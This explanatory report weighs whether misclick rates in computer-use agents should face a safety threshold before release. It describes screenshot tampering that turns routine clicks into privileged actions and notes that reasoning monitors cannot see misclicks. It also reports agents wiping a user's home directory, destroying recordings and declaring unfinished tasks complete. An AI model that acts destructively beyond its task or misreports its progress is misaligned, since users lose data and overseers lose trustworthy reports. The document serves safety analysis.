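# Should Grounding Accuracy in Computer-Use Agents Be Treated as a Safety Property or Left to Better Models?

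## How a computer-use agent turns an instruction into a click

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software through the screen, the mouse and the keyboard. A person states a goal in plain language, and the agent opens programs, fills in forms and presses buttons, usually working from screenshots. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) names Claude Cowork and OpenAI Codex as commercial examples.

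Before a computer-use agent can click a button, it has to turn a description ("the Save button") into a location on the screen. Researchers call this step grounding. An agent can get everything else right and still click the wrong control a few pixels away. Developers could treat grounding accuracy as a safety property and set a threshold that an agent has to meet before release, or they could treat it as one more skill that improves with each new model.

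### One step of the loop

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, describe computer use as a loop. The agent receives an observation, typically a screenshot, and produces an action such as click(300, 540). The action changes the state of the computer, and the agent receives a new screenshot. The loop runs until the agent declares the task finished or infeasible, or until it has used up its allowance of steps. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, write the same thing as a formula. Leaving out the memory of past runs that they add, it is

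aₜ ~ π(· | I, hₜ, oₜ)

where I is the user's instruction, hₜ the last few screenshots and actions, oₜ the current screenshot, π the model, and aₜ the action that comes out.

In a hypothetical example, an accounts page shows a supplier's invoice with two buttons under it, "Review details" and "Pay now". The user has asked the agent to check the amount against the order. The screen is 1920 pixels wide and 1080 high. "Review details" spans pixels 1200 to 1340 horizontally and 820 to 856 vertically. "Pay now" starts 12 pixels to its right and spans 1352 to 1452 horizontally.

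The step begins with the screenshot. In the screenshot-only setting, the model gets only this picture, with no list of buttons. Software cuts the picture into small squares and converts them into tokens, the units a language model processes. *FocusUI* (Ouyang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 4,700 tokens for a 2560 by 1440 pixel screen, which works out to one token per square of roughly 28 by 28 pixels. The gap between the two buttons is narrower than one of these squares.

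Next the model chooses a target. It might write that the amount is in the details, so it should open "Review details". It then has to give the target's location, most commonly by writing the coordinates as text, such as click(1270, 838) for the middle of the button. Ouyang and colleagues instead use a model that scores the squares themselves and picks the region with the highest score. Xie and colleagues also tried numbering the controls on the screenshot, so that the model outputs a number and a program looks up the position.

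In a common arrangement described on XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page, a general model plans and a specialised model, the grounder, finds the spot to click. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "native agent" for a single model that does both. Even a single model can get worse at locating targets while its general understanding of images holds up. Ouyang and colleagues tested ways of discarding unneeded image tokens that work well for general image understanding. On grounding tasks, accuracy dropped sharply and clicks on small targets shifted, because the deletions disturbed the information about where each square of the image had been.

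When the agent clicks, the operating system receives only two coordinates, so the reasoning behind them has no effect on what happens next. If the point is inside "Review details", the next screenshot shows the details. If it is in the gap between buttons, the next screenshot looks the same as the last one. If it is at (1361, 840), 21 pixels past the edge of the correct button, the next screenshot may show a payment confirmation.

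That new screenshot is the agent's evidence of what it did, but agents do not always use it well. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, found a run in which the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times on a page that never changed. Choi and colleagues describe an agent that had to play a network stream in the VLC media player. It reached the correct dialog, missed the Play button, and treated the task as complete.

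### Grounding errors and planning errors

An agent can make a payment nobody asked for through either a grounding error or a planning error, and the two look the same from the outside. In a grounding error, the agent might aim at "Review details" but click "Pay now". In a planning error, it might wrongly decide that paying is the next step and click "Pay now" as intended.

Choi and colleagues use the agent's written reasoning to distinguish grounding errors from other failures. They record a grounding error only if the reasoning names the correct target and the click or other low-level action then misses it. If the reasoning names a different target, they record one of two other failures. "Cognitive failure" means that the agent misunderstood the task or the next step, for instance by deciding to pay an invoice because it looks fine. "Visual state misunderstanding" means that it misread the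 screen, for instance by assuming that the details were already open. This report counts both as planning errors, a term the study does not use. The study's remaining category, "hidden operation blindness", covers agents that never find a command hidden in a menu or behind a keyboard shortcut.

The rule is clear in principle, but applying it requires the agent's written reasoning. Yang and colleagues train their agents partly on examples that go straight to the action, and an agent that outputs only click(1361, 840) leaves no evidence of what it meant to click. When an agent does write out its reasoning, that reasoning may not accurately reflect how it produced the coordinates, and the rule provides no way to detect this.

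Counts of grounding errors depend heavily on the definition. Choi and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and had another language model label the failures. The labels included a grounding error in 27.5% of tasks on OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, and in 70.0% of a sample of 50 tasks from WebForge, a web benchmark. Dong and colleagues examined 122 genuine failures from five benchmarks and attributed 9 (about 7%) to grounding, even though their definition is broader and also covers picking the wrong control.

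Much of that gap comes from how the two studies count failures. Choi and colleagues attach every label that fits a failed task, whereas Dong and colleagues assign only the earliest failure that made the run unsuccessful. If a bad plan had already doomed a run, Choi and colleagues would therefore still count a later misclick, but Dong and colleagues would not. The studies also used different agents and tasks. The labels are uncertain too. The two language models that Dong and colleagues used as judges agreed well on whether the agent had really failed (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but only moderately on why (0.41).

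### How a click earns a score

Benchmarks for grounding use a simpler test that needs no reasoning at all. An annotator draws a box around the target, and a click at (x, y) is correct if the point falls inside:

left ≤ x ≤ right and top ≤ y ≤ bottom

Click accuracy is the share of clicks that pass. For the invoice page, with "Review details" as the target, it comes out like this.

| Target named in the reasoning | Point clicked | What lies there | Type of error | Score |
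|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Review details" | (1270, 838) | "Review details" | none | hit |
| "Review details" | (1346, 838) | the gap | grounding error | miss |
| "Review details" | (1361, 840) | "Pay now" | grounding error (wrong-element click) | miss |
| "Pay now" | (1400, 838) | "Pay now" | planning error | miss |

The harmless click in the gap and the click that sends money earn the same zero, so the score carries no information about damage.

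*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) is the benchmark that appears most often in this debate. It contains 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, from 23 professional applications, such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB, across three operating systems. People with at least five years' experience of the software captured the screens, during their normal work where possible, then drew a box around each target and wrote the instructions. At least two annotators reviewed each item. A model gets the whole screenshot and one instruction and, according to EvalScope's *ScreenSpot-Pro* documentation, answers with a single point.

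The targets average 0.07% of the screen area, compared with 2.01% in the older ScreenSpot test, which used cropped images. On a screen divided into 4,700 squares, the average target would cover about three. Icons without a text label are harder to hit than text. The best stand-alone model in the 2025 paper hit 28.1% of text targets and 4.0% of icons. Its overall score was 18.9%, which newer models have since passed.

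The same paper shows that a model can know a lot about an interface and still be bad at pointing to things in it. GPT-4o scored 0.8% when asked to point directly. Li and colleagues then used it only to suggest where on the screen to look, left the pointing to the model that had scored 18.9%, and the pair reached 48.1%. GPT-4o helped partly because it knew which controls tend to appear near each other. For example, a "new" button is typically near "delete". That proximity helps with the search, but it also means that a near miss can land on a control with a very different effect.

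Li and colleagues state that ScreenSpot-Pro leaves out planning and execution because of software licences, so nothing happens after the click. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* criticises grounding tests more generally for reducing the problem to short descriptions of a target, when real use also requires understanding layout and fine manipulation. Its own test, OSWorld-G, has 564 samples meant to cover these skills.

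OSWorld instead measures whether an agent completes a whole task. Its 369 tasks run on a real Ubuntu desktop inside a virtual machine, and scripts inspect the result. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, for example, a script checks whether the browser still has any. An agent can still get full marks after a misclick if it notices and recovers, but an agent with a bad plan fails even if every click is accurate. Side effects that the script doesn't check don't affect the score, and no damage lasts because the virtual machine resets to a saved state.

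*OSWorld 2.0* extends this to 108 workflows, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours and Claude Opus 4.7 an average of 318 tool calls. It awards partial credit and includes separate reports on safety-sensitive actions. Its main score is still based on the final state, though, and Dong and colleagues point out that a success rate doesn't show whether an agent failed because of a wrong plan or a wrong click. They also found that 10 of the 57 OSWorld failures they audited were due to faults in the checker or the task.

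Click accuracy measures clicks in isolation, without their consequences. Whole-task success reflects some of those consequences but doesn't show whether individual clicks were correct. Neither figure measures how often an agent presses the wrong button while carrying out a task.

### The question and the two positions

The dispute is over what developers should do about that rate. They could measure it, set a maximum, and withhold an agent or some of its powers until the rate falls below it. Or they could rely on capability scaling, meaning larger or better-trained general models, to lower the rate, and spend their safety effort elsewhere.

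People who want a limit argue that grounding errors cap how safe an agent can be, however good its intentions. Suppose an agent understands the user perfectly and correctly decides to review an invoice before anyone pays it. If its click lands on "Pay now", the invoice is paid without review. Making the agent more honest or more obedient would not have prevented the misclick, and a monitor reading its reasoning would have found nothing wrong. On this view, developers should know how often such misclicks happen, and should keep agents away from actions that are hard to undo, such as paying, sending and deleting, until the rate is low enough.

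People who would leave grounding accuracy to better models see a misclick as an ordinary capability failure, like a wrong sum or a mistranslated word. They argue that misclicks make an agent a poor product, so its developer has a strong commercial reason to fix them without a safety rule. They can also point out that the causes of failure have changed. In 2024, Xie and colleagues listed grounding first among the reasons the best model completed only 12.24% of OSWorld tasks. By June 2026, *OSWorld 2.0* attributed the failures of leading agents to forgotten constraints, missed information and skipped checks, and explicitly not to basic control of the interface. They would add that a formal limit on misclicks ties up scarce safety staff on a problem that is already shrinking without one.

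### Three meanings of "safety property"

Much of the disagreement hangs on a phrase that people use in at least three ways.

Calling an ability a safety property can mean that its failure can cause harm. Grounding easily meets this definition, as in the invoice example, but so do many other abilities, including arithmetic in an agent that handles money.

Calling grounding a safety property can mean that it does not improve by itself as models improve. People often think of honesty or obedience this way, since a more capable model is not necessarily more honest or obedient. For grounding, the evidence is mixed. The change between the two OSWorld papers suggests that it does improve with other skills. But Yang and colleagues report that training on long written reasoning often makes grounding less accurate. And when Choi and colleagues gave their agent full screenshots from past runs, its success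 rate on OSWorld rose from 18.3% to 20.4%, but the share of tasks with a grounding error also rose, from 27.5% to 36.1%. Both results come from small models, and both teams then reduced the problem with ordinary engineering. The results show that grounding can lag behind other skills for a while, but not that it needs safety researchers to fix it.

"Safety property" can also mean a property that a developer must show meets a limit before release. People choose to adopt this requirement, so measuring a model can't show whether it applies. They normally adopt it because failure could cause harm. In the full sense, then, a safety property is one whose failure can cause harm and which someone therefore measures against a limit it must meet before release. This definition applies even if the property would have improved anyway. For example, regulators still test car brakes, although commercial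 pressure has been improving them for a century.

For this reason, people on the two sides often talk past each other. One person calls grounding a safety property with the payment in mind, and the other calls it a capability problem with the next model in mind. Both can be right. They really disagree only over the limit, and a definition can't settle that because it depends on how often clicks still miss once models have improved, how many clicks agents make, how much harm a miss does, and how often something stops it in time. Which team should be responsible for it is a separate question.

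## Why perception errors can cause harm whatever the agent intends

The argument for a limit starts from an agent with perfect intentions, like the one that means only to review an invoice but pays it. Its four premises are about the click itself.

The agent works in the user's session with the user's authority, so a button it presses has the same effect as if the user had pressed it. It can click in a different place from the one it intended. Some controls do damage when pressed by mistake, and no safeguard stops every wrong click in time. If all four premises are true, the agent will sometimes cause harm however good its intentions are.

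### The chance of harm per action

How often this happens depends on three probabilities:

h = p × q × (1 − d)

Here h is the chance that an action causes harm, p is the chance that the click lands on something unintended, and q is the chance that such a stray click would do damage. If it would, d is the chance that the error is intercepted, meaning that a check, a confirmation or an undo function stops or reverses it before it does lasting harm.

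On the invoice page, the agent aims at "Review details". Suppose that 2% of such clicks go astray, that a quarter of the stray clicks land on "Pay now" while the rest hit empty screen, and that the company's payment checks stop 90% of the mistaken payments. These numbers are invented, but they show how the formula works:

h = 0.02 × 0.25 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.0005

That is one unwanted payment in every 2,000 clicks. A worse agent would also make payments it had wrongly decided to make, so better intentions and plans can reduce the total to h but no lower. The next four sections cover p, then the number of actions, then q, then d.

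All three values have to describe the same clicks. Suppose an agent makes half its clicks on large buttons, which it never misses, and half on crowded toolbars, where it misses 4% of the time. Its average p is 2%. If half the neighbouring controls on the toolbars do damage and none around the large buttons do, averaging over all screens gives q = 25%. But every miss happens on a toolbar, so the true q is 50%, and the harm is twice the estimate from the averages.

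Good intentions still make some difference. A well-meaning agent will report a payment it didn't plan, which raises d, but it can't report a mistake it hasn't noticed. It can also use a keyboard shortcut where a click looks risky.

Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, from October 2024, describes Claude causing damage without bad intent. While staff were recording demonstrations, Claude accidentally clicked to stop a long-running screen recording, and all the footage was lost. Anthropic doesn't say what Claude was trying to click, so this may not have been a grounding error in the strict sense. Anthropic described the episode as amusing, and the loss was small, but nothing stopped the accidental click from doing damage.

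### The visual confused deputy

Liu, He and colleagues (2026) give the fullest published statement of the argument in *Visual Confused Deputy*. They argue that developers should treat an agent's mistakes about what is on the screen as a security problem, whereas most earlier work treated them as limits on performance.

In their definition, the model f receives a screenshot s′ and produces an action a = f(s′). A visual confused deputy event occurs when the model means to act on one element, e_perceived, but the coordinates in a fall on a different element of the real display, e_actual. On the invoice page, e_perceived is "Review details", a is click(1361, 840), and e_actual is "Pay now".

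The definition doesn't require damage, so even an agent that opens the wrong help page meets it. The definition therefore covers events that count towards p but doesn't determine q or d.

The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had given its compiler, a program that translates source code, permission to write in the compiler's own directory so that it could save usage statistics. That directory also held the company's billing file. A user ran the compiler and entered the billing file's name as the destination for optional debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and Tymshare lost the billing information.

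Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own directory permission, with no way to specify which one it was using. The code for the debugging output was correct when written but became dangerous when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy proposed using capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and authorise a program to write to it. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler, so the compiler could not have overwritten the file on the user's behalf.

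In Liu and colleagues' version, the agent software has the authority to click anywhere, the language model supplies the intention, and the model may be wrong about what is at the coordinates. The parallel is loose for an ordinary grounding error, because nobody has given the agent a misleading name and there is no second source of authority to confuse with the first. It is closer when an outsider has altered the screen, because the outsider then chooses the target while someone else supplies the authority.

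Hardy's point about permissions applies in both cases, because a pair of coordinates identifies a spot on the screen but carries no permission of its own. The click can therefore do anything the session allows. Liu and colleagues point out that an access rule receiving only click(450, 320) can't determine what the click will do without the screenshot.

One paper identifies three reasons an agent may click the wrong thing: grounding errors, screenshots altered by someone before the model receives them, and a screen that changes between the screenshot and the click. Its demonstration, which did not use a live model, showed that altering a screenshot could turn a routine click into a privileged action. Tampering requires an attacker who already controls software around the model, and better grounding doesn't prevent it, because an accurate model still clicks where the altered screenshot shows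 the target. A changing screen can cause a wrong click even with perfect grounding and no attacker.

### When the screen changes between look and click

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the time between screenshot and click for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks. That time averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. The model takes much of it to process the screenshot and produce its answer, and the screen can change before the click.

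Xu defines the resulting error as one in which the agent correctly chooses a point inside the intended element in its screenshot, but a different element occupies that point when the click arrives. The definition covers elements under an attacker's control, but ordinary web pages can produce the same mismatch.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement appears over part of the articles a moment after they load. An agent that chose its target from an earlier screenshot can click the advertisement and end up on another site. People easily notice and avoid such a change, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots may not see it until after the click. In 2024, Anthropic compared Claude's view of the screen to a flipbook, which can miss short-lived events.

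On the invoice page, a banner that loads late and pushes everything down by 40 pixels would be enough to cause a wrong click. The agent has correctly chosen (1270, 838), the middle of the "Review details" button, but the button's top edge is now at y = 860. The click lands on whatever was 40 pixels above the chosen point before the banner loaded.

Benchmarks such as ScreenSpot-Pro use still screenshots, so they can't detect errors caused by the screen changing before the agent clicks. A model could score 100% on them and still click the wrong control in real use. Some ways of improving grounding could even make these errors more likely, because a model that takes longer to find its target leaves more time for the screen to change.

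Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed scenarios and five real websites. Each agent failed on at least one type of change. When the layout moved, agents that clicked on coordinates hit the wrong target. Agents that identified elements through the page's underlying code often did better, because the action followed the element to its new position or failed if the element was gone.

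That protection doesn't cover changes in content. In one scenario, the user told the agent to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had looked. The buy button was still the correct target, but pressing it now broke the user's condition. Liu and colleagues' definition excludes this case because the intended and actual elements are the same, and a click-accuracy test would count the click as correct.

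Checking the page again just before the click shortens the time in which the page can change without the agent noticing. Jiang and colleagues built a monitor that watches the page while the agent plans, and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. This cuts that time from seconds to roughly a hundred milliseconds. The monitor can't eliminate it, because browsers give outside programs no standard way to freeze a page.

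Neither study shows how much changing screens add to p in everyday use. Xu measured how long the interval lasts, not how often something changes during it. Jiang and colleagues scheduled the changes in their scenarios, so their failure rates don't show how often agents would meet such changes by chance.

### Why an agent's own check may repeat the mistake

Liu and colleagues call it circular to have an agent check each click before making it, because the check relies on the same perception that produced the error. On the invoice page, the agent mistakes (1361, 840) for part of "Review details". When it checks whether the click is safe, it reasons correctly that opening the details changes nothing, so it clicks the wrong button.

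The value of a check depends on how much its mistakes overlap with the agent's. If 2% of clicks are wrong and a checker misses 5% of those, only 0.1% of all clicks are both wrong and unnoticed. If the checker repeats every mistake the agent makes, that figure stays at 2%, however well the checker does on other clicks.

Complete overlap is plausible for tampered screenshots, because a second look at the same altered picture shows the same false button. For grounding errors, Liu and colleagues' claim is too strong as a general rule. Finding a small button on a large screen is a different task from naming what lies under a given point, and a model that can't find the button may still be able to name what it clicked, especially with an enlarged view. The agent may also notice the error after the click, because a payment confirmation looks very different from a page of invoice details. But agents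 can overlook even plain evidence, as one did when it missed VLC's Play button and treated its task as complete.

Liu and colleagues didn't measure the overlap. Their six evaluations test their own guardrail, which runs outside the agent, and none has an agent re-examine its own clicks.

The same weakness can affect prompts that ask the user for permission. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) lists hard-to-reverse mistakes as one of the risks of Operator, its browser agent. It lists confirmation prompts before critical actions as one of the safeguards. For a later version of Operator, OpenAI reported a confirmation rate of 94%, up from 92%, and a rate of 100% for the financial transactions in its test set.

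But if the model decides when to ask, these rates describe only cases in which it could tell that an action was critical. An agent that thinks it is opening a details page has no reason to ask, so d for misclicks could be far below 94%. A dialog that the accounting software opens whenever someone presses "Pay now" works better here because it responds to the actual click, although the agent still has to read it and decline.

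### A limit on the whole system

Some risk remains as long as p and q are above zero and d is below one. If q is zero, the agent can misclick often without doing any damage. Suppose the company gives its invoice agent an account that can read invoices but not pay them. Clicking "Pay now" then has no effect, and h falls from one in 2,000 to zero even though the model and its misclick rate stay the same. This is close to Hardy's remedy, since the agent no longer holds a permission that its task doesn't need. If d is one, because some check stops every mistaken payment, h is also zero.

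So the limit applies to the whole system, including its permissions, its software and the people who supervise it. Halving p halves h, and so does raising d from 0.9 to 0.95. A developer can work on whichever is cheaper to improve.

Even p depends on more than the model. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* lists sending screenshots that exceed the model's resolution limits as the most common cause of poor click accuracy. It also warns that Mac screenshots often have twice the resolution of the screen's coordinates. A button centred at (635, 419) on the screen would appear at (1270, 838) in such a screenshot. If the developer doesn't halve the model's coordinates, even a model with perfect grounding will click in the wrong place.

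People who want a limit on grounding errors can reply that q and d rarely reach their ideal values. Computer-use agents are appealing largely because they can operate whatever is on the screen, and an agent that can't pay, send or delete is less useful. Liu and colleagues describe the entire screen as the agent's tool, which makes it hard to list in advance everything a stray click might do.

A more serious objection is that the formula fits almost any skill. A payment for the wrong amount also has a frequency, a cost and a chance of interception. In 2026, The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in a handful of cases while running with full access and without a sandbox, which would have contained the damage. The model had tried to redirect a variable to a temporary directory and accidentally wiped the user's home directory. OpenAI called this "an honest mistake".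 The error did more damage than most misclicks, although it didn't involve a click.

The formula alone therefore gives no reason to single out grounding, whether or not one calls such mistakes alignment failures. To justify that, misclicks would need to be more frequent, more damaging or harder to catch than other errors. They probably are harder to catch for anyone monitoring the agent's reasoning, which may show a wrong sum or a faulty command but not a misclick.

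### Where the 56.7% figure comes from

Liu and colleagues write that 56.7% of agents' actions miss their intended target, and use this to support their claim that grounding errors are the dominant cause of visual confused deputy events. They cite Jia, Liao and colleagues' *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), which doesn't report such a figure.

Jia and colleagues extended OSWorld with 158 software tools that an agent can call instead of clicking. Installing an extension in a code editor, for example, takes one tool call but at least four steps through the interface. The researchers measured the share of tasks that agents completed, the share they completed while correctly choosing whether to use the tools, and the average number of steps. None of these metrics scores individual clicks.

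The best single model, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 43.3% of the tasks when it had the tools and a limit of 50 steps, so it failed 56.7%. Liu and colleagues almost certainly mistook this failure rate for the share of actions that missed. They also give the number of tasks as 369, the size of the original OSWorld, but Jia and colleagues' annotated set has 361 because they excluded eight tasks that use Google Drive.

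The 43.3% task completion rate would also be implausible as a measure of click accuracy. Claude 4 Sonnet took an average of 20.1 steps per task in that setting. If each step had a 43.3% chance of hitting its target, the chance of 20 hits in a row would be below one in ten million. This comparison is rough because agents can retry after a miss and some steps are not clicks. Still, an agent with such low accuracy would find it hard to complete 43.3% of tasks.

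Agents also fail tasks because they plan badly, choose the wrong tool or run out of steps. Dong and colleagues traced only about 7% of the failures they examined to grounding.

Liu and colleagues' argument still holds after the correction, because it needs only that p be above zero. But the correction removes their main evidence that misclicks are common in ordinary tasks. They also cite the 18.9% from the 2025 ScreenSpot-Pro paper. That figure does measure click accuracy, but it is outdated and comes from a deliberately difficult benchmark.

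If the other values in the invoice example stay the same, raising p from 2% to 56.7% would increase unwanted payments from one in 2,000 clicks to about one in 70. Liu and colleagues expect better models to help only a little, because they believe grounding accuracy improves only weakly with model size.

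## How far better models have reduced grounding errors

Liu and colleagues made that prediction in March 2026, citing the 18.9% that the best stand-alone model had scored on ScreenSpot-Pro in early 2025. Newer models do far better on the same test. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, gives a score of 92.7%.

### ScreenSpot-Pro scores since early 2025

The first two scores in the table come from Li and colleagues' original paper, and Google reported the one for Gemini 3 Pro. The Opus scores come from a system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks, that Anthropic published in May 2026. The Mythos scores come from Anthropic's June system card, and the last two scores come from OpenAI. "With tools" means the model could crop and enlarge parts of the screenshot, or run Python code on it, before answering. The table lists Gemini 3 Pro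 as running without tools, which is an assumption.

| Reported | Model | Score without tools | Misses | Score with tools | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | GPT-4o | 0.8% | 99.2% | – | – |
| Early 2025 | OS-Atlas-7B | 18.9% | 81.1% | – | – |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 72.7% | 27.3% | – | – |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.5% | 20.5% | 87.6% | 12.4% |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.3% | 17.7% | 87.9% | 12.1% |
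| June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 79.3% | 20.7% | 93.0% | 7.0% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 87.3% | 12.7% | 90.7% | 9.3% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% | 23.1% | – | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | 7.3% | – | – |

Scores with and without tools need separate comparisons. Without tools, Opus 4.8 scored 82.3% and Astra scored 92.7%, so Opus missed more than twice as often. With tools, Opus scored 87.9%, which is fairly close to Astra's score without them.

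For safety, misses matter more than hits. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's score rose from 76.9% to 92.7%, so the miss rate fell from 23.1% to 7.3%. On the benchmark's 1,581 items, misses fell by roughly two-thirds, from about 365 to about 115. If p on the invoice page fell by the same proportion, from 2% to about 0.63%, unwanted payments would fall from one in 2,000 clicks to about one in 6,300. Nobody has shown that a gain on this benchmark reduces errors on ordinary screens by the same proportion.

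Progress has also been uneven. With tools, Opus 4.8 barely improved on Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 did much better than Mythos Preview without tools, but with tools it did worse, missing 9.3% of targets compared with 7.0% for the older model. Upgrading to a newer model can therefore increase misclicks in some setups.

### The case for leaving it to better models

Still, the best stand-alone model in Li and colleagues' paper missed eleven times as often as Astra, and the two results are less than two years apart. No regulator required this improvement, which fits the argument that developers have commercial reasons to make it. OpenAI lists its ScreenSpot-Pro score under "Computer Use", next to OSWorld 2.0, and has a separate table for alignment.

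Supporters of this view can also argue that a fixed limit would quickly have become outdated. Suppose a safety team in early 2025 had required a score of 50% before release. Every stand-alone model in the original paper would have failed, but by the end of that year Gemini 3 Pro would have passed by more than 20 points. The rule would have stopped constraining the leading models almost as soon as the team had built the process to enforce it. The team could have spent those months on problems that product teams have less reason to solve, such as agents that deceive their users.

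The gains also have several sources. Developers can give models sharper images, train them on more examples of clicking, let them zoom in, or have them avoid clicking altogether. If one of these stops helping, the others may continue to.

### Model size and model training

Liu and colleagues' claim was specifically about model size, and it can't be tested with this table. Successive commercial models also differ in training and image resolution, and their developers don't publish their sizes.

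Wang and Huang (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *Seg2Click*, where they trained four sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of openly available models, on the same data with the same method. The models range from 0.8 billion to 9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The paper then splits the ScreenSpot-Pro results by how much of the screen each target covers.

| Target's share of the screen | Targets | Score, 0.8B | Score, 9B | Gain in points | Reduction in misses |
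|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.01% | 259 | 9.27% | 23.17% | 13.90 | 15% |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,062 | 46.33% | 58.10% | 11.77 | 22% |
| Over 0.1% | 260 | 70.77% | 75.38% | 4.62 | 16% |
| All targets | 1,581 | 44.28% | 55.22% | 10.94 | 20% |

Accuracy rose by the most points on the smallest targets, which is encouraging because they are the hardest to hit. But even the largest model missed more than three-quarters of them. Relative to the 0.8B model's misses, the reduction was largest on medium-sized targets.

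Overall, a model eleven times larger made only a fifth fewer errors, and the improvement was uneven. With 4 billion parameters instead of 2 billion, the model hit 21 more medium targets but 6 fewer of the smallest and 9 fewer of the largest. "Review details" covers about 0.24% of its screen, so it would belong with the largest targets, where the 2B and 9B models scored the same.

Results that Wang and Huang collected from other papers show a similar pattern. On the older and easier ScreenSpot test, the 72B version of UI-TARS, a model built for operating interfaces, scored 88.4%, slightly below the 7B version's 89.5%. UGround, another grounding model, did improve with size, but only by about three points.

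Better training and design made a larger difference at roughly constant size. Among models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Wang and Huang list ScreenSpot-Pro scores of 18.9% for OS-Atlas, 35.7% for UI-TARS, 44.6% for GUI-Actor and 55.2% for their own system. The underlying general models also improved, so the grounding methods account for only part of the gain.

Liu and colleagues were therefore largely right about size, at least for models this small, but wrong to conclude that better models would help only a little. The figures support relying on capability scaling, which includes better training as well as larger models, but not the stronger idea that grounding errors disappear as a by-product of making models bigger. Many of the gains came from work specifically on grounding, and future gains may need the same.

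### How training improves a click

The basic training material is a large set of screenshots, each with a description of a target and its location. Wang and Huang used about 1.25 million records from six public collections. A model that writes coordinates usually learns to reproduce one marked point for each target, which is slightly the wrong objective. Training penalises a click elsewhere on the "Review details" button for differing from the marked point, even though it would work just as well. The model also doesn't learn that a click just beyond the edge can press another button.

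Seg2Click instead predicts the whole area in which a click would be correct. Software cuts a screenshot into squares, and the gap between two buttons can be narrower than one square, as on the invoice page. A method that gives each square a single score can't separate the parts of a square that lie on different controls. For the Qwen3.5 models, Seg2Click gives each square 1,024 scores, one for each of its pixels in the processed image. It then finds the largest connected patch of pixels scoring at least 0.5 and clicks at its centre.

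On the 0.8B model, Seg2Click scored 44.28% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 42.76% for the version that writes coordinates, a difference of 24 hits. Some of this modest gain could come from extra capacity, because Seg2Click trains about three times as many parameters.

Reinforcement learning uses a different training signal. The model tries several clicks on the same screenshot, a program checks whether each one landed inside the target's box, and training makes the successful clicks more likely. The benchmark uses the same test, so neither the training nor the benchmark accounts for how much damage a wrong click would do. OpenAI names reinforcement learning as one of the areas of research behind GPT-6 Astra but doesn't say how much it contributed to clicking accuracy.

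Results in *MHVF* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) suggest that specialised training can more than double grounding accuracy. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B hit 23.6% of ScreenSpot-Pro targets. Three models with the same architecture and about the same size, but trained for grounding, hit between 48.3% and 50.3%.

### Sharper images and zooming in

A model can't accurately locate something that is barely visible in its screenshot. Before testing, Anthropic shrank each screenshot to the largest size the model accepts, which is up to 1,568 pixels on a side for Mythos Preview and up to 2,576 for Mythos 5. An icon 32 pixels wide in a 3,840-pixel-wide screenshot therefore shrinks to at most 13 pixels for Mythos Preview and about 21 for Mythos 5.

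The higher resolution probably accounts for part of Mythos 5's eight-point lead without tools. The scores with tools support this. Mythos Preview gained 13.7 points once it could crop the screenshot and enlarge the relevant part, while Mythos 5, which already had a sharper image, gained only 3.4. Mythos Preview seems to have often identified the right target but lacked the image detail to place the click accurately. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't show exactly how much the resolution contributed.

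*All Things How* reports a similar jump between two other models: Claude Opus 4.6 scored 69.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro, and Opus 4.7, which accepts images of up to 2,576 pixels, scored ten points higher.

Chen and colleagues' method, MHVF, uses zooming to improve an existing model's accuracy without further training. The model first makes one best guess at the target's location and eight more varied guesses. Software groups guesses that lie close together and crops up to four areas around them. The model looks for the target again in each enlarged crop. Software then draws a red ring at each new location, and the model answers whether the ringed element matches the instruction. The location's score is how strongly the model favors "yes" over "no". The method repeats the search inside the highest-scoring crop, then clicks the highest-scoring location from either round.

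With this procedure, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 23.6% to 53.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro, and even the specialised UI-Venus-Ground-7B rose from 50.3% to 66.6%. Accuracy improved with the same model finding the targets and judging the results, which bears on Liu and colleagues' claim that it is circular for a model to check its own clicks. However, the gain reflects the zooming and the checking together.

More searching doesn't help every model. GTA1-7B gained 9.8 points on ScreenSpot-Pro but lost 0.2 to 3.0 points on three other benchmarks. The procedure can take up to 29 model outputs per click, although some are only one word long. On a live screen, the resulting delay could cause more late clicks, which ScreenSpot-Pro can't detect.

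### Agents that avoid clicking

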